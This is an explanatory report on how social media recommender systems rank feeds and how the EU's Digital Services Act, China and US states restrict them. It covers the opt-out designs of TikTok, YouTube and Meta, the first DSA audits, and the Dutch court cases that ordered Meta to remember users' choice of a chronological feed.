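# What happened when governments restricted algorithmic feeds

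## What is an algorithmic feed, and how can a law restrict one?

In an algorithmic feed, also called a personalised feed, software known as a recommender system chooses and orders posts or videos by predicting what a particular user will engage with. Engagement means user actions that a platform can record, such as liking a post, replying to it or watching a video to the end. Examples of algorithmic feeds include TikTok's For You page, the LinkedIn feed and the For You tab on X (formerly Twitter).

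In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users saw posts from the accounts they had subscribed to, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Resharing then let posts spread from one account's followers to another's. Twitter kept roughly this model until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. The older model is close to what people now call a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. TikTok moved furthest from that model. Its users need not follow anyone, because the system can recommend a video from any account.

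Since 2022 the European Union, China and several US states have restricted feeds themselves as well as the content in them. How the software builds a feed determines what such a rule can change.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked list

X has published a description of its system, along with code that it first released on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X (2026) describes four main steps in the process.

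1. Gathering candidates. No platform can score every post it holds in the moment before the screen fills, so a fast first pass cuts the pool down. X takes recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers. To find the strangers' posts, one model turns the user's past engagement into a long list of numbers, another model does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers lie closest to the user's. It then discards posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts with words the user has muted.
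2. Predicting actions. A second model takes the user's engagement history and each remaining post, and estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions. These include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on the post, but also blocking the author and reporting the post.
3. Combining the predictions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and reposts carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones.
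4. Ordering by score. The post with the highest score goes first, with some adjustments. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, for example, so that one person does not fill the screen.

The third step is the core of the system. In general form, the score of post *p* for user *u* is

score(*u*, *p*) = *w*₁ × P₁(*u*, *p*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*u*, *p*) + … + *w*ₙ × Pₙ(*u*, *p*)

where each P is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each *w* is the weight of that action. A machine-learned model produces the probabilities. The weights are a choice of the company, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* notes that platforms change them often.

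X's account is a company's description of its own product, and the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubts, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, that releasing part of the code brings much clarity. But the evidence for the general pattern goes beyond X. In *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, found that most platforms' ranking is based on a weighted sum of this kind. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe the same sequence at LinkedIn, which has more than 1.2 billion members. The formula varies between platforms. YouTube ranks by expected watch time in minutes, and Facebook has adjusted the sum by how close the user is to the person posting.

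Platforms optimise for engagement largely because they can measure it. They can see immediately how a user responds to a post, but nobody can readily trace a user's satisfaction next year to one video today. LinkedIn's results show the commercial stakes. When its engineers replaced the old ranking model with one that uses up to 1,000 posts from a member's history and the member's response to each, time spent on the feed rose by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. The old model also used behavioural data, so these gains reflect only the value to LinkedIn of using that data better.

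The software doesn't need to understand people, or even posts, to do this. Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* reports a similar explanation from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which said its algorithm correlates user behaviour with features of the content. Individual predictions are also poor, though they are accurate in aggregate, over many users and posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

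### A toy example

Suppose Ines, who lives in Ghent and likes climbing, opens an app that has only three posts to show her. All the numbers below are invented. The app predicts three actions, weighting a like at 1, a reply at 10, and a tap on "hide this post" at −20.

| Post | Does Ines follow the account? | Age | Likes in her region | P(like) | P(reply) | P(hide) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
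| A: her sister's photo of a new flat | Yes | 5 minutes | 30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| B: a newspaper's report on a tram strike | Yes | 3 hours | 9,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| C: a stranger's climbing video | No | 1 day | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

For post C the sum is 1 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.08 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.90, so the personalised feed shows the posts in the order C, A, B. A feed ranked by regional popularity shows B, C, A. The chronological feed shows A, then B, and leaves out C because Ines does not follow the climber. On an app where most people follow few accounts, a chronological feed may be nearly empty, so a rule that requires "a feed without personalisation" can result in very different feeds depending on the platform.

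The ranking depends on the weights as well as the data. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, post A scores 0.30, post C scores 0.26, and the sister's photo moves to the top, even though the app has the same information about Ines as before.

### Profiling, and what "not personalised" might mean

EU law approaches personalisation through the concept of profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict their interests, preferences, behaviour, location or similar characteristics. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has written guidance on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In the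 draft version, the EDPB (2025) treated analysing behaviour to make predictions as profiling. Step 2 above is therefore profiling on any ordinary reading. A shop that shows every visitor its bestsellers first is not profiling, because it doesn't consider who the visitor is.

The boundary is harder to draw for feeds that fall between those two cases. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, equates a recommender without profiling with one that is not personalised, but only "roughly speaking". The qualification is needed because a feed can use several kinds of information about a user, which do not all raise the same problem.

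Ranking a feed by the user's past behaviour is the clearest case of personalisation, and it is what most people mean by the word. Past behaviour covers what the user liked, watched, skipped or lingered on, and it is the richest source of data a platform has. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos.

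Information about the present moment is harder to classify. When TikTok announced its EU option in August 2023, it promised popular videos from the user's area and around the world. The feed would still differ between Ghent and Naples, but few people would call that a profile. Using what someone does in the current session is closer to profiling. Hertel and colleagues found that if a LinkedIn member stays more than 15 seconds on the first post of a session, longer stays on later posts become more likely. A platform could discard each user's history after every visit and still adapt the feed from one swipe to the next. It would be predicting users' behaviour from their earlier behaviour, which looks like profiling on the EDPB's reading as long as the data relate to an identifiable person.

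Some data comes from the user's open choices, such as the accounts they follow, the language they set or the keywords they mute. A chronological feed uses the list of followed accounts, which is personal data, but predicts nothing from it. Pershan and McCrosky (2023), in *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act*, suggest that platforms could personalise from such explicit signals alone, so that users at least know what data they are giving. They count likes among these signals, though likes are harder to classify. Ines presses the like button on purpose, but only to please her sister, and the app then uses the like to estimate what she will watch next.

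Removing one sensitive category of data also doesn't help much. Pershan and McCrosky imagine a system whose only data about its users is the length of their hair. It shows an advertisement to a few people at random. Those with short hair click more often, so the system then shows it mostly to them. The system now favours men, although it has no record of anyone's gender. Platforms hold far richer data, so a rule that bans specific inputs may leave much of the targeting intact.

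It is also unclear whether a platform that stops using behavioural data to order the feed may keep collecting it in case the user switches back. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advises providers not to collect and process data to profile the user while the option without profiling is active. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had objected to the draft, arguing that neither law contains such a restriction and that people who move between feeds would find their personalised one worse each time they returned. Meta is probably right about the second point, but the main disagreement is whether a worse feed on return is a defect or simply a consequence of switching off. The EDPB kept its position and clarified in its report on the consultation (EDPB, 2026) that the advice concerns profiling for recommendations.

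### Four kinds of restriction

Laws on feeds differ most usefully by who has to do something before anything changes.

A right to opt out keeps the personalised feed but lets users leave it. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a non-profiling option, and China's rules require an off switch. Once the platform has built the alternative, the effect depends on whether users know the setting exists, find it, and like the result enough to stay. If Ines does nothing, she goes on seeing C, A, B. Platforms have little reason to make the alternative prominent, so the EDPB's guidelines tell them to present the options equally and avoid nudging people towards profiling, though Meta disputes that either law requires equal presentation.

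A law can instead require personalisation to be off by default. Everyone then starts with a non-personalised feed and keeps it unless they ask for the personalised one. A sentence in the EDPB's draft came close to requiring this in the EU by allowing a profiling-based feed only after the user had chosen it. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on how platforms may ask users to switch, since a prominent button on the opening screen could get most of them to do so immediately.

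Laws in New York and California ban what they call addictive feeds for minors unless a parent consents. These are broadly feeds that select posts using data about the user or the device. The platform has to withhold the feed until a parent consents, so it has to work out which users are minors. This requires age assurance, which means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. A child can get around the ban by entering a false date of birth, so the ban can be no more effective than the age check. Adults may also have to go through that check, although the ban does not apply to them.

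Finally, a law can require platforms to reduce the harm their feeds do without prescribing a particular feed. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, and it counts recommender system design among the sources of those risks. Users don't have to do anything, but the platform has to identify the harm, trace it to a feature and change that feature, and a regulator has to be able to tell whether the change worked. Cutting the weight of replies in the toy example would be one such change.

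This is hard even for a company with all the data. In 2018 Facebook changed its formula to favour posts from friends and family over media and brands. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the change had the opposite of its intended effect, and posts that provoked outrage gained reach. A second essay from the institute, which compares feeds to cars before crash tests, argues that nobody outside the companies can collect meaningful data on the harm that different feeds cause. A regulator enforcing such a duty therefore depends heavily on information from the company it supervises.

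One law can combine several of these approaches. The DSA contains both an opt-out and a duty to reduce harm, and China requires an off switch and also has officials supervise the algorithms.

### Main dates

| Date | Jurisdiction | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 | China | Regulators issue the rules on recommendation algorithms |
| 1 March 2022 | China | The rules take effect |
| 19 October 2022 | EU | Adoption of the DSA |
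| 25 August 2023 | EU | DSA obligations begin for the first group of very large platforms |
| 17 February 2024 | EU | The DSA applies in full |
| 20 June 2024 | New York | The governor signs the SAFE for Kids Act |
| 20 September 2024 | California | The governor signs Senate Bill 976 |
| November 2024 | China | The internet regulator opens a campaign against the misuse of algorithms |
| 17 September 2026 | EU | The EDPB adopts its final guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR |

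## What does the EU's Digital Services Act require, and what did platforms offer?

Three articles of the DSA govern the opt-out from personalised feeds. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Article 27 sets rules for how platforms explain their recommender systems and let users switch between versions, and Article 25 bans interfaces that manipulate users' decisions. The companies designed the alternative feeds themselves, and the feeds differ a good deal.

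### What the three articles require

Articles 25 and 27 apply to online platforms, services such as social networks and marketplaces that store what users post and spread it to the public. According to *The EU Digital Services Act*, firms with fewer than 50 employees and a small turnover are generally exempt.

Under Article 27, a platform must describe the "main parameters" of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, in plain language. The description must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. How much detail this requires is disputed. The law firm Freshfields reads the article as requiring neither a full list of parameters nor their individual weights. On that reading, the app in the toy example could tell Ines that replies count for more than likes because they show stronger interest, without telling her that the weights are 10 and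 1. In the doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026), Fabbri considers a stricter reading, in which "relative importance" means relative weight. Fabbri argues that Instagram would not comply under this reading, because its published descriptions list 442 signals and 55 user controls but do not explain how much the individual signals matter.

If a platform offers several ways of ordering its feed, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, with a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranked posts appear. The article does not require a platform to offer more than one way. A medium-sized social network that ranks everything by predicted engagement, with no alternative, can comply by describing its system.

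Article 38 requires very large online platforms to provide at least one option without profiling, as the GDPR defines it, for each of their recommender systems. One app usually contains many such systems. Fabbri counts ten on Instagram, including those that order comments, notifications and search results, so a switch that changes only the main feed does not meet the requirement. Article 38 also covers very large search engines, according to the European Parliament's summary of the act.

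The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, sets the threshold for a very large platform at 45 million monthly users, or about 10% of the EU's population. The Commission designates these platforms, and their extra obligations begin four months after it notifies the company. The first designations came on 25 April 2023, according to European Sources Online, so the first options appeared that August.

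Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines, such as making one choice more prominent than another, or asking users again for a decision they have already made. But the ban has a large exception for practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. A company could argue that a message urging users to turn profiling back on falls under the GDPR instead, because it concerns their personal data.

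If a very large platform breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, and it can also order changes to the service.

### What the articles leave open

None of the three articles requires the feed without profiling to be the default. *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* quotes an article by Luca Bertuzzi in the news outlet Euractiv, which reported that Christel Schaldemose, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, wanted platforms to turn personalisation off unless users opted in. Her proposal failed, and the legislators instead required platforms to provide one alternative.

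Platforms also decide how good the alternative is, as Amazon's challenge to the law showed. Amazon asked the General Court (2025), the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the designation of its store as a very large platform, or at least exempt it from Article 38 and from a duty to publish advertising data. It argued that without profiling, customers would struggle to find products they wanted and it would have to promote well-known brands at the expense of small sellers. The judges rejected the challenge on 19 November 2025. They said Article 38 cannot harm customers, who may keep the profiling-based recommendations or return to them at any time. On small sellers, they said a marketplace could let customers search by criteria, and that large companies can sell niche products too.

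Amazon also relied on freedom of expression. The judges agreed that Article 38 interferes with it by restricting how a marketplace presents products to anyone who chooses the option. They found the interference justified by consumer protection, and noted that Article 38 does not limit how a company presents products within the option. That freedom helped the article survive in court, but it is also the article's main weakness for users, because a company may meet the requirement with a feed that few people would want.

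One sentence of the judgment describes the option as a way to see only products selected without any reliance on the collection of users' personal data. Taken literally, this would rule out even a chronological feed or a feed of locally popular videos, since both use some personal data. But Article 38 refers only to profiling, so the judges probably worded the sentence loosely and did not mean to set a stricter test.

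The law is also unclear about how long a choice lasts. Article 27(3) allows users to change their preference at any time but does not specify whether the platform must remember it. An app that returned to the personalised feed at every launch would still, in a narrow sense, let users switch at any time. The best argument against such an app is recital 67, in the DSA's explanatory preamble, which lists default settings that are very difficult to change as an example of manipulative design. In 2025 a Dutch court had to decide whether Facebook and Instagram could reset users' choices in this way.

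### What the platforms built

According to TikTok (2023), its users in Europe could turn personalisation off by 28 August 2023. The For You and live-stream feeds then show popular videos instead of personal recommendations, so For You, the main feed, stays full even for users who follow nobody. Search shows popular content from the user's region in their preferred language, and the Following and Friends feeds show posts in chronological order.

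The switch is hard to find. Chitra Mohanlal, a researcher at the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, inspected TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and three shopping and travel sites. The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, published a summary of the findings. Mohanlal reports in *Investigation* that TikTok users have to tap and hold on a video to reach the switch. Users who have never heard of it have little reason to try this.

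Snapchat puts its option on a page separate from the feed. Snapchat and TikTok remember the user's choice on later visits, but Facebook went back to the personalised feed whenever Mohanlal closed and reopened the app. She judged that all three platforms formally met Article 38, but that their designs often made the option hard to select, which may breach Articles 25 and 27. Her exploratory study recorded what the interfaces looked like and did not test how many users could find the option.

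X already had an alternative before the obligations began. Its app shows a Following tab next to the For You tab, so users can leave the recommended feed with one tap, though they lose posts from strangers. Whether such a tab meets Article 38 depends on how it orders posts. Strict time order is acceptable, but ranking by predicted engagement is profiling, even though the user chose every account in the tab.

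Fabbri compared the platforms' audit reports with their mobile apps and found that YouTube, unlike Instagram and TikTok, has no single control for turning off profiling. Users instead have to turn off or delete several kinds of data, including their watch history, search history and activity on other Google services.

Fabbri also looked at the other controls on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and found that most let users reject content, for example by marking a video "not interested", but few let them request it. YouTube users can pick topics, but only from a list that YouTube generates from their existing recommendations. TikTok users can reset their feed, but then lose everything the system had learned, including the parts they liked. These options give little help to someone who wants a different personalised feed rather than an impersonal one. The DSA does not require more, since platforms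 can satisfy Article 38 by offering a single alternative without profiling.

### The complaint against YouTube

In March 2026 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association that campaigns for civil rights online, filed its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) with the Belgian telecoms regulator. In February its staff had checked YouTube's website and Android app to find out what a user must do to get recommendations without profiling.

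Users first have to know that the option exists, because none of the relevant screens mentions it. To get it, they have to turn off YouTube History, the list of videos they have watched. This takes at least five steps through the account settings on the website, and it takes seven in the Android app. During the process, users see a warning that the change "may limit or disable more personalised experiences across Google services". The setting then appears as "paused" rather than off.

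After that, YouTube's home page is blank except for a prompt to turn the history back on, which takes two clicks. Recommendations still appear beside any video the user plays. EDRi presumes these do not use profiling but did not test this.

The user also loses the list of watched videos. If Ines wants to find the climbing video she saw last week, she has to accept home page recommendations based on her history. YouTube's 2024 audit report lists turning the history off and deleting it as separate options, so EDRi's claim that users also lose all their past viewing data is doubtful. New videos are still not recorded while the history is off, and EDRi is right that a service can store a list for the user to consult without feeding it into the recommender system.

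EDRi bases its case on all three articles, but its argument from Article 27(3) seems the strongest. That provision requires the setting to be directly accessible from the section where the ranked items appear, and a setting several menus away from the home page is hard to describe that way.

The argument under Article 38 is that YouTube's home page is a separate recommender system, for which YouTube offers no alternative. Google could reply that an empty page involves no profiling and that the law sets no standard of quality. But Article 38 requires an option "for each" recommender system, and a page that recommends nothing is arguably not such an option. Compliance can be simple, as on LinkedIn, where users can choose between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first" at the top of the feed.

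EDRi objects under Article 25 to the warnings and to the permanent invitation to switch back. The invitation resembles asking users again for a choice they have already made, a practice that the article names as a possible subject for guidelines. Google could rely on the exception for practices covered by the GDPR, because a watch history is personal data.

Google's likely defence appears in YouTube's 2024 audit. According to Fabbri, the auditors counted the options to remove videos from the watch history, or to turn off or delete the history, search history and account activity, as evidence of compliance with Article 38. The auditors and EDRi largely agree about what YouTube offers. They disagree about whether a way to stop profiling only has to exist, or whether an ordinary user must also be able to find it and still have a usable home page.

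EDRi asked for a selector on the home page, next to the search bar, that works independently of the watch history and keeps its setting across devices. It also wants YouTube to fill the page with popular or curated videos and to remove the invitation to switch back. Because the case concerns a very large platform, EDRi proposed that the Belgian regulator ask the Commission to examine it.

### The yearly audits

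A very large platform must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the DSA at least once a year. Under Article 37, the auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor also recommends changes, and the platform has one month to report the measures it will take or justify not following the recommendations. The audit itself carries no fine, but the Commission can use the report in its own investigations.

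The platform still chooses the auditor and pays it. Fabbri, drawing on work by Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, points out that the platform also makes the first proposal for the benchmarks the auditor will test it against. Auditors may accept different benchmarks, so platforms have an incentive to pick a lenient auditor. The Commission's rules also let the firm that audits a company's accounts carry out its DSA audit, which gives the firm a reason to keep the client happy.

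*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested the same legal requirements, including Articles 27(3) and 38, in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The audits covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok.

For YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after it changed the options. It concluded that the options influence the system, but gave no figures for the size of the effect. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram are nearly identical. It inspected both services and confirmed that a control was available and directly and easily accessible. KPMG could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the period, because it lacked sufficient evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems.

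According to Solarova and colleagues, the auditors' methods suit accounting controls, which stay the same until someone changes them. An auditor inspects documents, interviews managers and checks that a control works at one point in time. Companies constantly retrain and adjust their recommender systems, so a check in March is weak evidence of how a system behaves in June.

The researchers identify a more basic gap in auditing Article 38. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a mode labelled as non-personalised, but these methods cannot show whether that mode has stopped profiling or has only dropped some data and kept similar targeting by other means. Pershan and McCrosky's hair-length example illustrates the same problem, since a system can infer what it no longer records. The audits also did not examine whether users understand the options or notice a difference after using them.

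The auditors also reached opposite conclusions about similar products. EY gave Instagram and YouTube positive assessments on Articles 27 and 38, while KPMG gave TikTok negative ones on Article 38 and most of Article 27. Solarova and colleagues note that the auditor that admitted the limits of its evidence reached negative conclusions, while claims backed by little data received positive ones.

Fabbri's paper offers a second explanation, that the firms read the law differently. KPMG did not count keyword filters as "options" under Article 27, because they only remove content from the pool and leave the main parameters unchanged. It excluded general settings and the non-personalised feed for similar reasons. EY accepted comparable controls. Since the controls on the three platforms differ only slightly, Fabbri argues that the verdicts depend mainly on each auditor's interpretation. The two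 explanations could both be true, and under either one a positive opinion is weak evidence that a platform's opt-out works. KPMG objected under Article 38 only because the required option had been missing from TikTok's Stories for part of the period.

A negative audit opinion led to little, at least on paper. TikTok replied that it would complete its assessment of the relevant processes and strengthen its controls "as appropriate". Fabbri notes that TikTok repeated this sentence throughout the document without explaining how it would change the options.

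Solarova and colleagues worked from the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. Their findings also cover only the first round of audits, when auditors had no earlier practice to follow, and later rounds may be better.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also test the systems from outside, with automated accounts that imitate users. For Article 38, an auditor could create two Dutch-language accounts in Ghent, one that watches climbing videos and one that watches cooking videos, then switch off personalisation in both and compare the feeds. If the climbing account still got more climbing videos than the cooking account, the platform would probably still be profiling. This test doesn't rely on the company's explanations, which can be wrong. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar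 videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

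## Why did Dutch courts order Meta to change its feed settings?

Since the summer of 2023, Facebook and Instagram have offered Europeans a chronological feed that doesn't use profiling, but neither app saved a user's choice of that feed. Bits of Freedom, whose researcher had noticed this on Facebook, sued Meta in Amsterdam in September 2025 and won what appears to be the first court ruling on how a platform must build the opt-out from profiling. Meta changed its apps as a result, though only in the Netherlands.

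### How Meta's option worked

The most detailed description is in *Complaint against Meta Platforms*, by Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and the Berlin civil liberties organisation GFF. The four groups filed it in April 2025 with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, on behalf of an Irish user of both apps. The regulator supervises Meta under the DSA because the company has its EU base in Ireland.

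They had checked Facebook and Instagram in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. Facebook's personalised feed appeared as soon as a user opened the app. To see posts in time order, a mobile user had to open the menu, find "Feeds" and go to a separate page, which they counted as four steps on a phone and three on a computer. The only change found between the second and third checks was that Meta had moved "Feeds" from the bottom of the menu to the top. The label did not indicate that the posts were in time order, and users could discover this only from the small timestamps. Instagram's "Following" feed was easier to reach, two taps from the home screen, but it also lacked an explanation.

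Both apps went back to the personalised feed when the user reopened them and, as the Dutch court later found, when the user moved between sections. If Ines chose the Following feed to see her sister's photos and then opened Reels, the short-video section, she had to choose Following again.

Users who switched to the chronological version also lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages, Instagram's private chat, according to Bits of Freedom (2025). A user who preferred the chronological posts might therefore still go back to the personalised feed because it was easier to message friends from there.

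### The order of 2 October 2025

Bits of Freedom asked Meta directly to respect users' choices instead of waiting for the Irish regulator, and went to court when talks failed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). The summons it served on 8 September named Meta's Irish and Dutch subsidiaries and the American parent (Bits of Freedom, 2025). It used a *kort geding*, a fast Dutch procedure in which a judge gives a provisional ruling on an urgent matter. It argued that the matter was urgent because the Netherlands would elect a new parliament on 29 October.

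On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled against the Irish subsidiary and dismissed the claims against the other two companies. It gave Meta two weeks to carry out two orders:

- Facebook and Instagram must keep a user's choice of feed when the user moves to another section, and when the user closes and reopens the app or website.
- The control for choosing a feed without profiling must be directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, on Facebook's home page, and in the Reels sections of both services.

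Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for every day or part of a day it failed to comply fully, up to €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands.

Fabbri reports in *Ineffective by design* that the judge also gave Meta a model to copy, the comments sections of its own apps, where users could press "For you" or "Latest" directly. Meta had therefore already built the kind of control the judge wanted, but not for the main feeds.

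The orders did not switch personalisation off for anyone. New users still start with the personalised feed and keep it unless they choose a different one.

### Why a choice has to last

Article 27(3) does not specify how long a user's choice of feed lasts, so the judge had to decide. The complainants in Ireland conceded that the text does not expressly require platforms to let users make the non-profiling feed their default. They argued that the words "select" and "modify" imply this requirement, because people normally "select" something once, and a right to modify a selection at any time makes sense only if the selection lasts until the user changes it.

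The Amsterdam judge reached the same conclusion. A user must deliberately leave the profiling-based feed, and the judge did not believe that someone who then taps from one section to another means to undo that decision. A summary for the Dutch parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications portal, states that a preference by definition persists until the user changes it.

The judge also relied on the law's purpose, finding that having to choose again at every launch causes "choice fatigue", which infringes users' autonomy and makes the design manipulative under Article 25. The complainants had pointed out that Meta overrode users' choices, which went further than asking them to choose again. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that platforms may still nudge users towards options they might have missed, provided this does not materially distort their decisions.

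The argument from the law's purpose seems much stronger than the argument from its wording, which is not conclusive because an app that resets itself still lets users switch whenever they like. Meta's design made people who rejected profiling keep repeating their choice, while those who accepted it never had to choose. If the law is meant to give users a real choice between two feeds, it is hard to see why only one choice should expire.

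The judge reasoned that the feed setting affects people's freedom to gather information, which is part of freedom of expression, because many get their news from these apps, especially before an election. Amazon had relied on freedom of expression to challenge the non-profiling option in the EU's General Court, but the Amsterdam judge used it to support users who wanted that option.

### Meta's defence

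Meta argued that the European Commission and regulators at the European level should decide the question, not national courts. Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed* also quotes the company as saying it had already made substantial changes to comply and was in intensive discussions with the Commission.

The Dutch government disagreed. In written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Kathmann*, 2025), ministers said that the DSA leaves room for civil lawsuits alongside supervision by regulators, and that Article 90 makes collective actions possible. That answers Meta's legal point, but the company also had a reasonable practical concern that national rulings could give one EU law different effects in different countries, which is what happened. But more than two years after the obligations began, the Commission had not published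 an interpretation of Article 27(3), so leaving the matter to it would have meant waiting longer.

Meta also said that the orders required radical changes that would take at least six to twelve months, yet it asked that any measures apply only until the election, which was less than a month away. If the judge had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to change anything. Fabbri concludes that Meta did not intend to comply at all, but this goes too far, because lawyers often make one argument as a fallback in case another fails.

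### The extension and the changes of January 2026

Meta missed the two-week deadline and asked the appeal court to suspend the orders until 31 January 2026. It said the changes affected the core of both systems, had to meet privacy and security rules, and needed testing as well as app store approval from Apple and Google.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) ruled on 28 October, the day before the election, and suspended the orders until 31 December. This gave Meta the three months it had mentioned, counted from 2 October. Bits of Freedom had suggested a quick temporary fix, but the judges thought this would save little time and carry much greater risks, and they wanted a lasting solution. Dutch voters went to the polls with the old settings, although Bits of Freedom had brought an urgent case because of the election.

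Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026. According to Bits of Freedom (2026), most Dutch users could then choose between a timeline based on Meta's profile of them and a chronological one, and the apps kept their choice. About 4% of users would not see the new version until mid-March, because Meta was still fixing bugs. The main rollout took about three months, half of Meta's minimum estimate. Including the last 4% of users, it took about five and a half months, so the estimate was pessimistic but not unreasonable.

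The daily penalty had applied since 1 January. On a strict calculation, Meta would owe up to €600,000 for the days before the launch. If the missing 4% also counted as a failure to comply fully, Meta would have reached the €5 million cap on 19 February. The appeal judges did not decide whether Meta owed anything.

### The appeal ruling of 10 March 2026

Meta appealed soon after the first ruling, saying it "fundamentally" disagreed. One working day before the hearing on 26 January, it withdrew its main grounds, including its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It told the court that it still rejected that finding and would contest it in full proceedings. Bits of Freedom prematurely took the withdrawal to mean that the changes were permanent.

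The remaining issues were mostly procedural. Meta argued that the case was no longer urgent once the election was over. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) rejected this, holding that a claim to stop an ongoing breach and protect access to information is urgent by its nature. It accepted that the original two-week deadline had been unrealistic.

The judges doubled the cap on the penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old cap after 50 days, which the judges considered too weak an incentive for a company with its finances. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta would reach the new cap after 100 days, and further delay would add no penalty under this order.

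The appeal judges did not review the finding that Meta had breached the DSA, because Meta had stopped contesting it. The detailed reasoning on persistence therefore comes from a single judge in a provisional procedure. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a joint statement by the four complainants, presents the appeal ruling as confirming the breach. But the passage it quotes comes from the judges' description of what Bits of Freedom wanted to stop, where the judgment has the word "alleged" in brackets.

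### What the courts refused

Bits of Freedom also lost on some points. It objected to the small "v" beside the words "For You" on Instagram's iPhone home page and in its comments sections, because it thought too few users would understand that this downward arrow opens a menu with the other feed. The appeal judges relied on Meta's explanation of the symbol, which Bits of Freedom had not contradicted, and found it sufficiently plausible that people recognise the "v" as a common sign for a dropdown menu. A test with ordinary users would have been better evidence for either side.

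The courts never decided whether Meta may remove functions from the chronological version. Bits of Freedom complained about this in the first case but did not ask for an order to stop it. On appeal, it did not challenge the judge's finding on that point or add a claim, so the appeal judges disregarded the issue.

The Dutch orders require Meta to make the chronological feed easy to find and to remember when users choose it, but do not require that feed to be as useful as the personalised one. This may be an important gap, because a platform that wanted users to return to the personalised feed could make the chronological one slightly inconvenient and let them switch back on their own. Whether the DSA permits this is still open.

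### The Supreme Court and the full proceedings

After the appeal ruling, a Meta spokesperson said the company was confident in its compliance and would challenge the decision in "full scale" proceedings, Sterling reports in *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. These proceedings would examine the alleged breach in more depth than the fast procedure allowed.

Bits of Freedom reported on 21 May 2026 that Meta had also taken the fast-track case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. The court had not ruled when Fabbri wrote, some time after July. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could set a precedent across the EU, and a ruling for Meta might bring back the old feed in the Netherlands. The precedent may be narrower, since the appeal judgment deals mainly with urgency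 and penalties. In any case, the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the DSA.

### Users elsewhere in the EU

Meta made the changes only for users in the Netherlands. Instagram remembers when a user there chooses the Following feed, but not when a user in Belgium does. Yet the Dutch ministers told parliament that the judge had interpreted existing EU rules and had not set a stricter national standard. If the judge was right, the version Meta offers in the rest of the EU breaks the same law.

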